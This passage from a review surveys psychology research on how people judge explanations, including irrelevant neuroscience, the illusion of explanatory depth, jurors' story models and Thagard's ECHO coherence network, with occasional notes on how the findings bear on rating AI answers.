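The second study was an online experiment with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. They gave 1,624 ratings of explanations for all 18 of the original findings. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the scale from −3 to 3. In Väth and colleagues' statistical model, a good explanation doubled the odds of a higher rating. The effect of irrelevant neuroscience depended on expertise, and the published coefficients imply the following:

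| Level of expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating with neuroscience, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 times |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 times |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 times |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 times |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 times |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 times |

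Adding a sentence about the brain raised an explanation's rating among people with only a high school diploma as much as actually explaining the finding did, but it lowered the rating among neuroscientists. These estimates are approximate, especially for the least and most expert raters, because they come from a model in which each step up in expertise has the same effect.

Väth and colleagues found that experts were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some experts even gave circular explanations two or three points. The researchers suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own field. The study included only 84 people with a doctorate or academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so it could also have missed a real difference. In a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues, experts rated good explanations at 1.53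 and bad ones at −0.66, a much larger gap.

Weak materials may also have contributed. Väth and colleagues found that ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations. One item that Weisberg and colleagues used was about the difference between seeing and imagining an object. The good explanation said that the brain "uses the same process" for both, and the bad one replaced this with "results in the same array of responses". Many participants saw no difference between the two, which may reflect the wording more than their ability to judge explanations.

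The evidence is therefore fairly good that expertise can make people less impressed by irrelevant detail, but mixed on whether it can help them recognise a missing explanation. The protection also seems to be limited to the expert's own field. Students who have taken an introductory neuroscience course are still swayed by irrelevant detail, as are scientists from other disciplines. A physicist who evaluates a medical answer should therefore probably count as a lay reader.

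### Meaningless mathematics and pseudo-profound statements

Kimmo Eriksson found a similar effect with mathematics in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), where people rated the abstract of a scientific paper more highly if it contained a meaningless equation. This seems to conflict with Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' experiments, where the ineffective natural-science sentences included some mathematics, such as a formula for how long an eye movement takes. But the tasks differed, and an equation in an abstract may suggest that the researchers did careful work, which is relevant to judging a paper. The eye-movement formula accompanied an explanation of why babies can do simple arithmetic, and it is less obviously a reason for that ability.

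Pseudo-profound statements are grammatical sentences that string impressive words together without a clear meaning. Väth and colleagues cite Pennycook and colleagues (2015), who found that people who reflected less and had weaker verbal and numerical skills were more likely to accept such statements. Reflection thus appears to protect people from pseudo-profound statements, although it did little against irrelevant neuroscience. This may be because readers can discover that a sentence lacks meaning by trying to say what it means. Doing the same with a statement that the frontal lobe handles self-knowledge reveals no problem, because the statement is meaningful and may well be true.

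### When jargon puts readers off

More technical language is not always more persuasive. Väth and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that clear and simple information works better than pompous language. Bullock and colleagues (2019) treat jargon as a barrier to science communication because it affects people's sense of their own understanding. Silas and colleagues (2021) gave people explanations with irrelevant neuroscience and measured their intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19.

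The two sets of findings can both be right, because the experiments use technical language differently. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to an easy-to-read explanation, so readers could still follow it and be impressed by the addition. Jargon that replaces ordinary words can stop readers from following the text at all, and readers who feel lost are unlikely to feel that anything has been explained to them. The amount of jargon also matters. Weisberg and colleagues found that "parietal lobe" worked no better or worse than plainer words, and readers can easily skip a few such terms, but not a paragraph full of them.

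The purpose of the text could also matter. People can rate how satisfying an explanation is without acting on it, but getting vaccinated means acting on what they have read, and they may hesitate if they don't understand it. To test these ideas, an experiment would need to vary how much jargon a text contains and whether the jargon replaces plain language or only accompanies it, and to measure both satisfaction and belief.

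## Self-assessment studies of how well people think they understand

Readers who like an explanation may also feel that they understand it, even when they don't. Psychologists have studied this error mainly with everyday objects. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood objects such as zippers, had them write out how the objects worked, and then asked them to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, which suggested that people had overrated their understanding at first. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

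These experiments mainly measure how well people think they understand something before anyone explains it to them. Someone reading an AI's answer has to judge how well they understand an explanation they were given. People could be good at one of these judgments and bad at the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the 2002 procedure, as do Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, who adapted it for 83 undergraduates. It had six steps:

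1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep, expert understanding), with descriptions of a crossbow as examples.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding of those four again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave a third rating. For a manual air pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle causes air to enter the chamber.
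5. They read a short expert explanation and rated, in the light of it, how well they had understood the item before.
6. They rated how well they understood it now.

The evidence for the illusion is that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, and after answering a diagnostic question about it, than they did at first. Rozenblit and Keil found this drop for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides. They found a much smaller drop for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films, and none for procedures, such as baking a cake. They concluded that people are not simply overconfident about everything they know. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found the same difference between devices and procedures in children.

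A likely reason for the difference is that people can quickly test their knowledge of a procedure or a fact. Someone who claims to know the capital of Peru either thinks of Lima or doesn't, but someone who claims to know how a zipper works may just picture it closing, without checking whether they can explain how it does.

The contrast has not fully replicated. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, found the illusion for familiar films and confirmed that it was absent for common procedures. But when people rated procedures along with other items, the illusion disappeared. The size of the drop in ratings therefore seems to depend on what else people are rating.

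### Do people discover specific gaps?

The usual explanation is that ratings drop because people notice specific gaps in their knowledge when they try to write an explanation. Someone explaining a zipper, for example, realises that they don't know what the slider does. If so, explaining a zipper should lower their rating for zippers but not change their rating for snow.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. The second experiment added a group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. The third replaced four of the devices with two natural phenomena and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The table shows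 how far the average ratings fell on a seven-point scale.

| | The item people explained | The other five items | All six items after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Experiment 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. Ratings also fell among people who had only copied a text. They may have assumed that a researcher who asks the same question twice expects a different answer, and people often give higher subjective ratings the first time they are asked. Meyers and colleagues point out that some published findings on the illusion of explanatory depth could partly reflect these effects of repeated rating, because not every experiment had a comparison group.

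Much of the remaining effect is on the items people did not explain. Compared with copying, explaining lowered ratings of these items by a further 0.25 points in the second experiment and 0.27 in the third, both more than chance would easily produce. For the explained item, the extra drop was 0.17 points in the second experiment, significant only on a one-tailed test, and 0.06 in the third, with a standard error of about 0.13 (calculated from the published test statistics). Each person explained just one item, so these estimates are imprecise, and Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining a different item lowers ratings more than explaining the item itself. Their participants also did not answer a diagnostic question, and doing so might have lowered the ratings further.

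The third experiment ended with 119 people in the explanation group and 145 in the copying group, possibly because more people dropped out when they had to explain something. If those who left were the least willing to reflect on what they knew, the results from those who stayed would exaggerate the effect. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the third experiment than in the second, although the group sizes were more unequal. This is only weak reassurance, because the two experiments also used different items.

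Meyers and colleagues suggest two alternatives to the idea that people discover specific gaps in their understanding. People might generalise from their ignorance of one thing to other things, or the illusion might be a form of general overconfidence that any failed explanation exposes. Writing an explanation may also change what people mean by "understand". The researchers tried to prevent this in the second and third experiments by telling participants from the start that understanding meant being able to describe an unbroken chain of causes, but people may not appreciate how hard this is until they try.

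One result from the third experiment fits the idea of a stricter standard. After explaining how a speedometer works, people rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher but their understanding of everything else lower, and the same happened with snow. Explaining the item had apparently not revealed any ignorance that they could generalise to the others. They may have felt that they had met the standard for that item and doubted that they could meet it for the rest. Only about 20 people explained each item, so the pattern could be due to chance.

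In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues collected all the second ratings on one page, which may have encouraged participants to compare the items. Wilson had people explain six devices and rate twelve. Ratings fell more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, the opposite of what Wilson expected. In a second experiment, part of the effect was still present a week later, even for devices that participants had not seen before, although Meyers and colleagues had expected it to be short-lived.

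People's ratings of their own understanding seem to depend partly on what they leave out of their explanations. According to Wilson, earlier work in the same laboratory found that people whose explanations had fewer causal links tended to lower their ratings more. But in Wilson's own experiment, the quality of people's explanations did not affect how much they lowered their ratings of how well they understood other devices. Trying to explain something may therefore reveal a specific gap and also make people more cautious in general.

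Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people repeat them. This can explain a fall in the average rating only if researchers chose the items because people had rated them highly. Meyers and colleagues did not select items this way, because they had participants rate all six again.

### Why the first rating is too high

People may give high first ratings because they are answering an easier question, such as what a device does or how to use it, and realise only later that the researchers wanted the mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how it uses short-range radio waves.

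Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this by asking half their participants from the start how deeply they understood the "physical-mechanical workings" of each device. This reduced the illusion by 0.6 standard deviations, and eliminated it for the air pump. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to have caused a good part of the effect. Experiments by Meyers and colleagues suggest that some of it remains even when the instructions are clearer. Participants who received detailed instructions gave lower first ratings for the same six devices (about 3.5, compared with 4.0 in the previous experiment), but explaining a device still lowered its rating by nearly as much as before.

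Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also wondered whether people know more than they write down, in which case the second rating would be too low. They had some participants compare each device with similar things before explaining it, to try to bring out knowledge of how its parts interact. Their explanations were still shallow, and their ratings dropped more.

Researchers have proposed several other causes of the illusion. People may concentrate on a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones, or think about the device too abstractly to notice the gaps in their understanding. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) tested whether power increases the illusion, as it should if it makes people think more abstractly. In three preregistered studies with 607 people, they found the illusion for devices again, but power made little difference to it.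 Another possible cause, more relevant to AI, is that people mistake knowledge they could look up for knowledge they have.

### Explaining policies

If people hold strong opinions because they overrate their understanding, exposing the illusion should make their opinions more moderate. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* that people who explained in detail how a policy works lowered their ratings of their own understanding and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for a preference did not have these effects, perhaps because a person can say that a tax is fair without knowing how it would work.

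In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments, running three studies with 1,054 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but none of the key effects was significant. The researchers also tested whether each effect could still be large enough for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it, and only one could. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to replicate the 2013 paper, lists this attempt and one other, both as failures. The other, by Walker and colleagues (2023), found that people took more extreme positions after articulating their understanding of a policy.

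People can thus come to feel they understand less without changing their beliefs. This weakens the case that they keep their beliefs because they overrate their understanding, at least in politics, where loyalty and values may matter more than knowing how a policy works. Someone judging an answer about chemistry has less reason to be loyal to a conclusion, so their opinion might be easier to change.

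In a 2020 study by Meyers and colleagues, people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards a consensus among economists than towards the same consensus among the public. They also did so after trying to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. Feeling ignorant apparently made them defer more to experts. Deferring to real economists is sensible, but people who treat a language model as an expert might accept more of its wrong answers for the same reason.

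Overrating their prior knowledge can also make people harder to persuade. Wilson notes that it may lead them to decline expert advice, and they may also reject a correct AI answer that contradicts them. So the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil discovered is not enough to predict that people will accept bad explanations. For that, people would have to overrate what they learned from the explanation.

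### Reading someone else's explanation

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. A researcher has to measure both to find out whether they match after someone reads an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their last rating after reading the expert explanation, and that rating measures only their sense of understanding. No test followed it, so a high rating could mean that people had learned something or just that they felt they had.

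Reading comprehension researchers ask people how well they understood a text and then test them on it. Lin and Zabrucky concluded in a 1998 review that college students' judgments of their own comprehension are generally inaccurate. Experience may help, since Brubaker-Ward found in 1995 that graduate students judged their comprehension more accurately than undergraduates did, and undergraduates more accurately than high-school students.

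Readers' judgments of their own understanding can be inaccurate in two ways, which resemble acceptance and discrimination: readers can overestimate how much they understand overall, and they can fail to tell which texts they understand better. Suppose readers expect to answer 80% of the questions about a set of texts correctly but manage only 50%. They are overconfident by 30 percentage points. If they expect 90% on the texts they understood best and 70% on the others, they can still tell which texts they understood better. Readers who expect 80% on every text are equally overconfident, but their expectations don't distinguish the texts they understood well from those they didn't.

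Explanations may lead people to overestimate their understanding more than other texts do. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that viewers who understand what happens in a physical process assume they also understand why. For example, a person may follow a video of a ball slowing down on a table and think they have understood friction. Pictures might add to the effect. In another experiment, people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane that gave them little useful information, yet they became more confident that they could land one themselves.

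People may think they understand a phenomenon without having read an explanation of it. Wilson describes experiments by Sloman and Rabb (2016) in which participants read about invented phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher if they believed that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was easily accessible to them. They can't have learned the mechanism, because there was none to learn. Some may have been reporting what people in general understand, as in "we know why the sky is blue", but they would still have been wrong about their own knowledge.

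Access to the internet seems to have a similar effect. Wilson cites Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), among others, for the finding that people think they know more about something if they could easily look it up. In later experiments, people who searched online for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers could have confused the internet with their own memory, but a simpler possibility is that seeing the search results first made the explanations feel familiar. People who saw a list of search results, with short extracts, before they read the explanations were as confident as those who had searched.

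This matters for applying the results to language models, because a chatbot often gives one finished answer without a list of results. That is closer to reading without searching, which produced less confidence. A summary of the model's reasoning might restore the effect if it appears before the answer and uses the same terms, because it would act as a preview. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by showing the same summary before or after the answer.

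*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that AI will make illusions of understanding worse, because people may count whatever they can easily ask an AI as something they know. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Research on search engines makes both ideas plausible, but the argument is still a prediction, and people could also feel they understand more because they really do learn from AI answers. Testing it would require asking readers to predict their score on questions about an answer, removing the answer, and then testing them. The experiment should include wrong answers as well as right ones, because readers could understand a wrong explanation fully without noticing that it is wrong.

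### Following a proof without being able to reproduce it

A rater may feel able to follow a mathematical proof but be unable to write it out afterwards. The feeling may still be accurate, because checking an argument can be much easier than producing it. For example, a person who would struggle to find the factors of 8,051 can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors by multiplying them. Similarly, a rater who has checked every step of a proof has good reason to accept it, even if they forget it within an hour.

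People can reproduce an argument and still miss its errors. Suppose an AI states that the equation *x*² = 3*x* has only one solution, because dividing both sides by *x* gives *x* = 3. Most people who remember some algebra can follow this and could repeat it from memory. But *x* = 0 is also a solution, which the argument misses because dividing by *x* is only valid if *x* is not zero. A rater who can explain why each step is allowed will find the mistake, while one who only recognises each step as ordinary algebra may not. Both might report that they followed the argument. A diagnostic question such as "What happens if *x* is 0?", similar to those Rozenblit and Keil used, would tell them apart.

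The feeling of following a proof is weak evidence that the proof is right if people have that feeling nearly as often with wrong proofs. The same is true of finding an explanation plausible. The studies of zippers and helicopters can't show how often people feel they understand a false explanation, because participants were judging their knowledge of real devices and had no false explanation to accept.

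The same studies suggest caution about having raters explain an answer before they judge it. If explaining one proof makes raters less sure that they understand any proof, they may reject more right answers along with the wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

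## Mock-jury studies of stories and coherence

Jurors have to produce some explanation of events before they can reach a verdict. The evidence at a trial arrives out of order, and each witness or exhibit supplies only one piece of what happened (Hastie and Pennington, 1996). The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange these pieces into a story and base their verdict on the story, not on the separate pieces. They tested this story model mainly with mock jurors, people who decide a simulated case, usually on their own.

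### From evidence to verdict

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide the decision into three stages:

1. The juror builds a story from the evidence, using knowledge of similar events and expectations about what a story contains, such as goals, actions and consequences. If a part is missing, such as a motive, the juror may infer it.
2. The juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. Each verdict has a list of requirements about who did it, their state of mind, the circumstances and the actions.
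3. The juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. For example, a juror may have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape", which a verdict of self-defence requires. If the story doesn't meet every requirement of a guilty verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

A juror's confidence depends partly on how well the story matches the verdict. It also depends on three properties of the story itself:

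- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story explains. Jurors should be more likely to accept a story with wider coverage, as The Open University's *Jury decision making* explains, and feel surer of it.
- Coherence combines completeness (the story has all its parts), consistency (it contains no contradictions) and plausibility (it resembles events the juror knows about or can imagine). A weakness in any of these should lower confidence.
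- Uniqueness means that the juror has no other coherent story. A juror who can tell two coherent stories should be less certain of either.

Plausibility varies from one juror to another. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) suggests that this is why Black and white Americans reacted so differently to the murder trial of O.J. Simpson, whose lawyers claimed that a racist detective had planted evidence. African-Americans knew of many more cases of police misconduct, so they would have found this story easier to construct and to believe (in Bayesian terms, the two groups had different priors).

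In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington expect jurors to be swayed by consistency and plausibility and to give too little weight to witnesses' credibility. That seems to conflict with Hahn and colleagues' finding that a source's reliability had the largest effect on how convincing people found an argument. But participants in Hahn's study read short dialogues with one source each, whereas a juror has to keep track of many witnesses.

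### Interviews and recognition memory

In their first study, *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie showed people recruited from jury pools a videotaped trial in which Frank Johnson admitted killing Alan Caldwell in a fight outside a bar. The mock jurors chose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty by reason of self-defence, and interviewers asked them about the evidence and the verdicts.

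The jurors' summaries of the evidence took the form of stories, with events linked by causes and intentions. Jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories, but did not differ systematically in how they understood or applied the verdicts. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* (Byrne, 1995) reproduces diagrams of two of these stories. Juror 109, who voted not guilty, described Caldwell hitting Johnson and pulling a razor, and Johnson wanting to protect himself. Juror 128, who saw the same evidence but voted for first-degree murder, described Caldwell hitting Johnson but did not mention a razor.

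The interviews left open whether mock jurors would construct stories without being asked to describe the case. In a 1988 study, Pennington and Hastie therefore used a memory test. After reaching a verdict, people read a series of sentences and judged which had been part of the evidence. They were more likely to say a sentence had been in the evidence if it came from the story that matched their verdict than if it came from a story that matched another verdict. This was true even of sentences that had never appeared in the evidence, so people had apparently added parts of the story themselves and then remembered them as testimony.

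Neither study establishes that the stories caused the verdicts. A juror could decide that Johnson was guilty and only then make up a story to justify it.

### The order of the evidence

To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each side's story was to construct. They had 130 college students listen to a tape of 100 sentences of evidence from the Johnson case, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, the order of the original events, or in witness order, the order of testimony at the real trial. The prosecution always went first. The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows how many convicted.

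| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

With the same sentences, the conviction rate was 78% when the prosecution's evidence was easier to follow as a story and 31% when the defence's was. On average, putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised the conviction rate by 21.5 percentage points, and doing so for the defence's evidence lowered it by 25.5. If the four groups were equal in size, each difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

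The order in which students heard the evidence was not itself evidence of what Johnson did, so by the Bayesian standard it should not have mattered. Some students may have missed how the scrambled facts fitted together, so the effect of order does not show that they preferred a good story to good evidence. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because in experiments Pennington and Hastie published in 1992, people remembered the evidence equally well however easy the story was to construct.

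When both sides used the same order, the conviction rate was about the same whether that was story order (59%) or witness order (63%). Story order helped each side by a similar amount, so the two advantages roughly cancelled out when both sides had it. (Researchers have also tried showing people the case for and against an AI's answer.)

The results for confidence fit the model less well. If uniqueness makes jurors more certain, students who heard two clear stories should have been unsure which to believe, but they were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, though they take it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. Perhaps a clear rival story makes it easier to see what is wrong with it. Students' ratings of the strength of each side's case fit the idea of uniqueness better, because they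 depended on the order of both sides' evidence.

In the 1992 experiments, how well the story model fit also depended on when people gave their judgments. It fit people who made a single judgment at the end. When people had to give a judgment after each block of evidence, a simpler model in which each block raises or lowers belief fit better. Judging an explanation one step at a time might likewise make people less susceptible to the story as a whole, but the experiments did not test this.

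### Rival accounts and later tests

The main rivals to the story model are algebraic models, in which a juror gives each item of evidence a value and a weight and adds up the weighted values. In the story model, an item's meaning depends on the other evidence. A knife in Johnson's pocket suggests planning if he fetched it after a quarrel, but little if he carried it every day. A juror who gives the knife a fixed value before considering the rest of the evidence cannot take account of this. Hastie and Pennington accept that algebraic models can describe the overall pattern of jurors' decisions, but say that they leave out how jurors understand the evidence.

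In their chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), Pennington and Hastie also accept that algebraic models are adequate when there are only a few independent items of evidence and people know in advance what they have to judge. They do not expect people to construct explanations in routine cases, such as when a doctor immediately recognises a familiar pattern of symptoms. The story model may therefore be of little use for explaining how people judge a short answer that makes a single claim.

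Other theories attribute verdicts to the juror's personality or politics, or to mental shortcuts such as convicting a defendant who looks like a typical criminal. Hastie and Pennington found signs of such influences but consider them only parts of the process. They acknowledge that they had not studied cases likely to provoke strong emotion or prejudice, where shortcuts might matter more.

Later work extended the model to civil cases. Hastie describes a study in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages, for example after an assault in a poorly guarded shopping mall. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative of the events, and three organised their thoughts around the legal requirements. Only one considered every requirement in the judge's instructions. The narratives usually included guesses about motives, and the most common guess among those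 who held the company liable was "corporate greed".

Hastie also reports a 2002 finding by McKenzie, Lee and Chen that people who heard a weak prosecution story convicted more often if the defence answered with a weak story than if it offered none. This may be reasonable, because if jurors assume that the defence has told the best story it could find, a weak one suggests that no good one exists. The inference would fail if the defence lawyer were incompetent.

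The review *Jury Decision Making* concludes that juries generally weigh the evidence and apply the law well. In an ordinary trial, the side with better evidence can probably also tell a more complete story, so judging by the story may work well. Pennington and Hastie's experiment separated story from evidence by presenting the same evidence in different orders.

### Computing coherence

Byrne criticises the story model for not defining its terms formally. A researcher who already knows a juror's verdict can interpret the juror's story as supporting it. The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a theory of explanatory coherence that avoids this problem, along with a computer program called ECHO that calculates which of several hypotheses to accept. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out seven principles:

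- Symmetry: if one claim coheres with another, the second also coheres with the first.
- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypothesis that helps to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these connections are.
- Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
- Data priority: reports of observations are somewhat acceptable on their own, but people can still reject them.
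- Contradiction: contradictory claims "incohere", meaning that accepting one counts against the other.
- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless they are connected by an explanation.
- Acceptability: whether to accept a claim depends on how well it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis that leaves much of the relevant evidence unexplained is less acceptable.

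ECHO represents each claim as a unit in a network, with an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). A link of weight 0.04 joins claims that cohere, and a link of weight −0.06 joins claims that don't. A special unit, whose activation is always 1, has a link of weight 0.04 to every observation. All the other units start at 0. On each cycle, ECHO first works out a unit's net input by multiplying the activation of each linked unit by the weight of the link and adding the results. It then updates the unit's activation:

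if the net input is positive: new = 0.95 × old + net input × (1 − old)

if the net input is negative: new = 0.95 × old + net input × (old + 1)

The factor of 0.95 makes activation decay by 5% per cycle unless other units sustain it.

### A small network

Suppose a juror in a simplified version of the Johnson case has two hypotheses and three pieces of evidence:

- H1: Johnson attacked first, as he had planned.
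- H2: Caldwell attacked first, with a razor.
- E1: Johnson brought a knife.
- E2: Johnson went back to the bar after Caldwell had threatened him.
- E3: A witness says that Caldwell was holding a razor.

H1 explains E1 and E2, H2 explains E3, and the two hypotheses contradict each other.

On the first cycle, each piece of evidence has a net input of 0.04 from the special unit, so its activation becomes 0.04. On the second, its activation rises to 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0764. In that cycle, H1 receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each of the two pieces of evidence it explains, for a net input of 0.0032, and H2 receives half as much. From the third cycle, the hypotheses also suppress each other. H2's net input is then 0.04 × 0.0764 from the witness's report minus 0.06 × 0.0032 from H1, or 0.0029.

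| Cycle | E1 and E2 | E3 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 0.408 | 0.387 | 0.224 | 0.052 |
| Settled | 0.553 | 0.371 | 0.546 | −0.264 |

H2 gains some activation at first, but H1's activation grows faster because H1 explains more. After about 37 cycles, H2's activation is negative. The network ends up accepting that Johnson attacked first.

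The acceptability of the evidence changes too. Without any hypotheses, all three pieces of evidence would have settled at 0.444. The knife and the return to the bar end up above this, while the witness's report ends up below it. Nothing in the network concerns the witness's honesty or eyesight, so the report becomes less acceptable only because it supports the losing hypothesis.

Thagard considers ECHO an efficient approximation to reasoning with probabilities. His largest network models the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy with 143 claims. A Bayesian network of the kind developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl would need 45,348 conditional probabilities for the same case, and ECHO's links could supply only 469 of them. But the approximation lets a claim become evidence for itself. In ECHO, H1 raises the activation of the knife evidence, which then gives more support to H1. Pearl's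 method prevents this by keeping the support that a claim gets from its causes separate from the support it gets from its effects.

People seem to follow some of Thagard's principles. Read and Marcus-Newhall found in 1993 that people preferred explanations that covered more of the evidence, needed fewer assumptions and had causes of their own. The strength of an explanation also depended on its competitors. ECHO closely reproduced the participants' ratings.

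Byrne used ECHO to model jurors 109 and 128, entering the stories they had told. The program reached the same verdict as each juror. For juror 109, "not guilty" had an activation of 0.34, well above first-degree murder at 0.12. For juror 128, the margin was narrower, with first-degree murder at 0.56 and second-degree murder at 0.49. When Byrne added the trial testimony, the network for juror 128 rejected almost all of Johnson's testimony, while the network for juror 109 accepted all of it.

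This is a modest test of the theory. It covers two jurors, and Byrne had to decide how to link the testimony to their stories. The jurors also described their stories after hearing the whole case, so the stories may have been justifications that already contained the verdicts the program recovered.

### When the verdict changes the evidence

ECHO implies that people's view of the evidence should shift as they approach a decision. Simon (2004) calls this coherence-based reasoning in *A Third View of the Black Box*. Facts and premises influence the conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also influences how people judge those facts and premises, which end up giving inflated support to the chosen decision.

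Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon reported the best-known evidence for this in 1999. They asked people to decide a libel case in which a software company sued an investor over a critical message he had posted on an internet bulletin board. The two sides disagreed on several points, such as whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone network. People rated the arguments before they knew about the case and again after deciding it. Their ratings shifted to fit their verdict, so a dispute that had seemed mixed came to seem one-sided. The shift began before they reached a final verdict, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to justify a choice already made.

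Some shifts of this kind are reasonable. If other evidence shows that Caldwell had no razor, a juror should put less trust in a witness who reported one. But whether the internet resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether a particular message was true. If a person's view of one changes to match their view of the other, the two points no longer support the verdict separately, and a person who counts both is counting the same evidence twice.

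A shift also makes people more confident than the original evidence justified. Asking them to review their reasons may not reveal this, because the reasons will have changed too. A rater who leans towards an answer early on could come to see a doubtful step in its explanation as sound.

### When coherence is evidence of truth

Agreement between sources can be very strong evidence even if each of them is unreliable. Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime and all are equally likely to be guilty. Each of two witnesses names the right suspect 40% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 40%. If both do so independently, it is

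(0.1 × 0.4²) / (0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.016 / 0.020 = 80%

The probability doubles because two mistaken witnesses would seldom pick the same innocent person. This holds only if the witnesses are independent and at least partly reliable. If the second copied the first, the probability would remain at 40%. If both named suspects at random, the probability of Smith's guilt would stay at 10% even when they agreed.

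Even when both conditions hold, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They consider several independent witnesses who each report a different claim. Let *x* be the probability that a witness asserts a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that they assert it if it is true. With three claims, the probability that all are true, given that the witnesses assert all three, is

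*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

where *a*₀ is the prior probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. The table applies this to two invented sets of claims. A good witness is ten times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one (*x* = 0.1), and a poor witness is twice as likely (*x* = 0.5).

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given good witnesses | All true, given poor witnesses |
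|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10% | 20% | 5% | 65% | 83% | 34% |
| Set B | 10% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 88% | 30% |

Set B is more likely to be true if the witnesses are good, and set A if they are poor. But how well a set of claims fits together does not depend on who reports them. Whichever set is more coherent will therefore be the less probable one for either good or poor witnesses. So no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more probable, even when their prior probabilities and witnesses are the same. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses whose reliability is itself uncertain. He also argues that coherence can make independent reports more credible only if they already have some credibility.

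These results don't prevent coherence from being a useful sign of truth in particular cases, as the example of the two witnesses shows. They do imply that a reader has to know something about where the claims came from. (A more complete story also makes more claims, which lowers the probability that all of them are true.)

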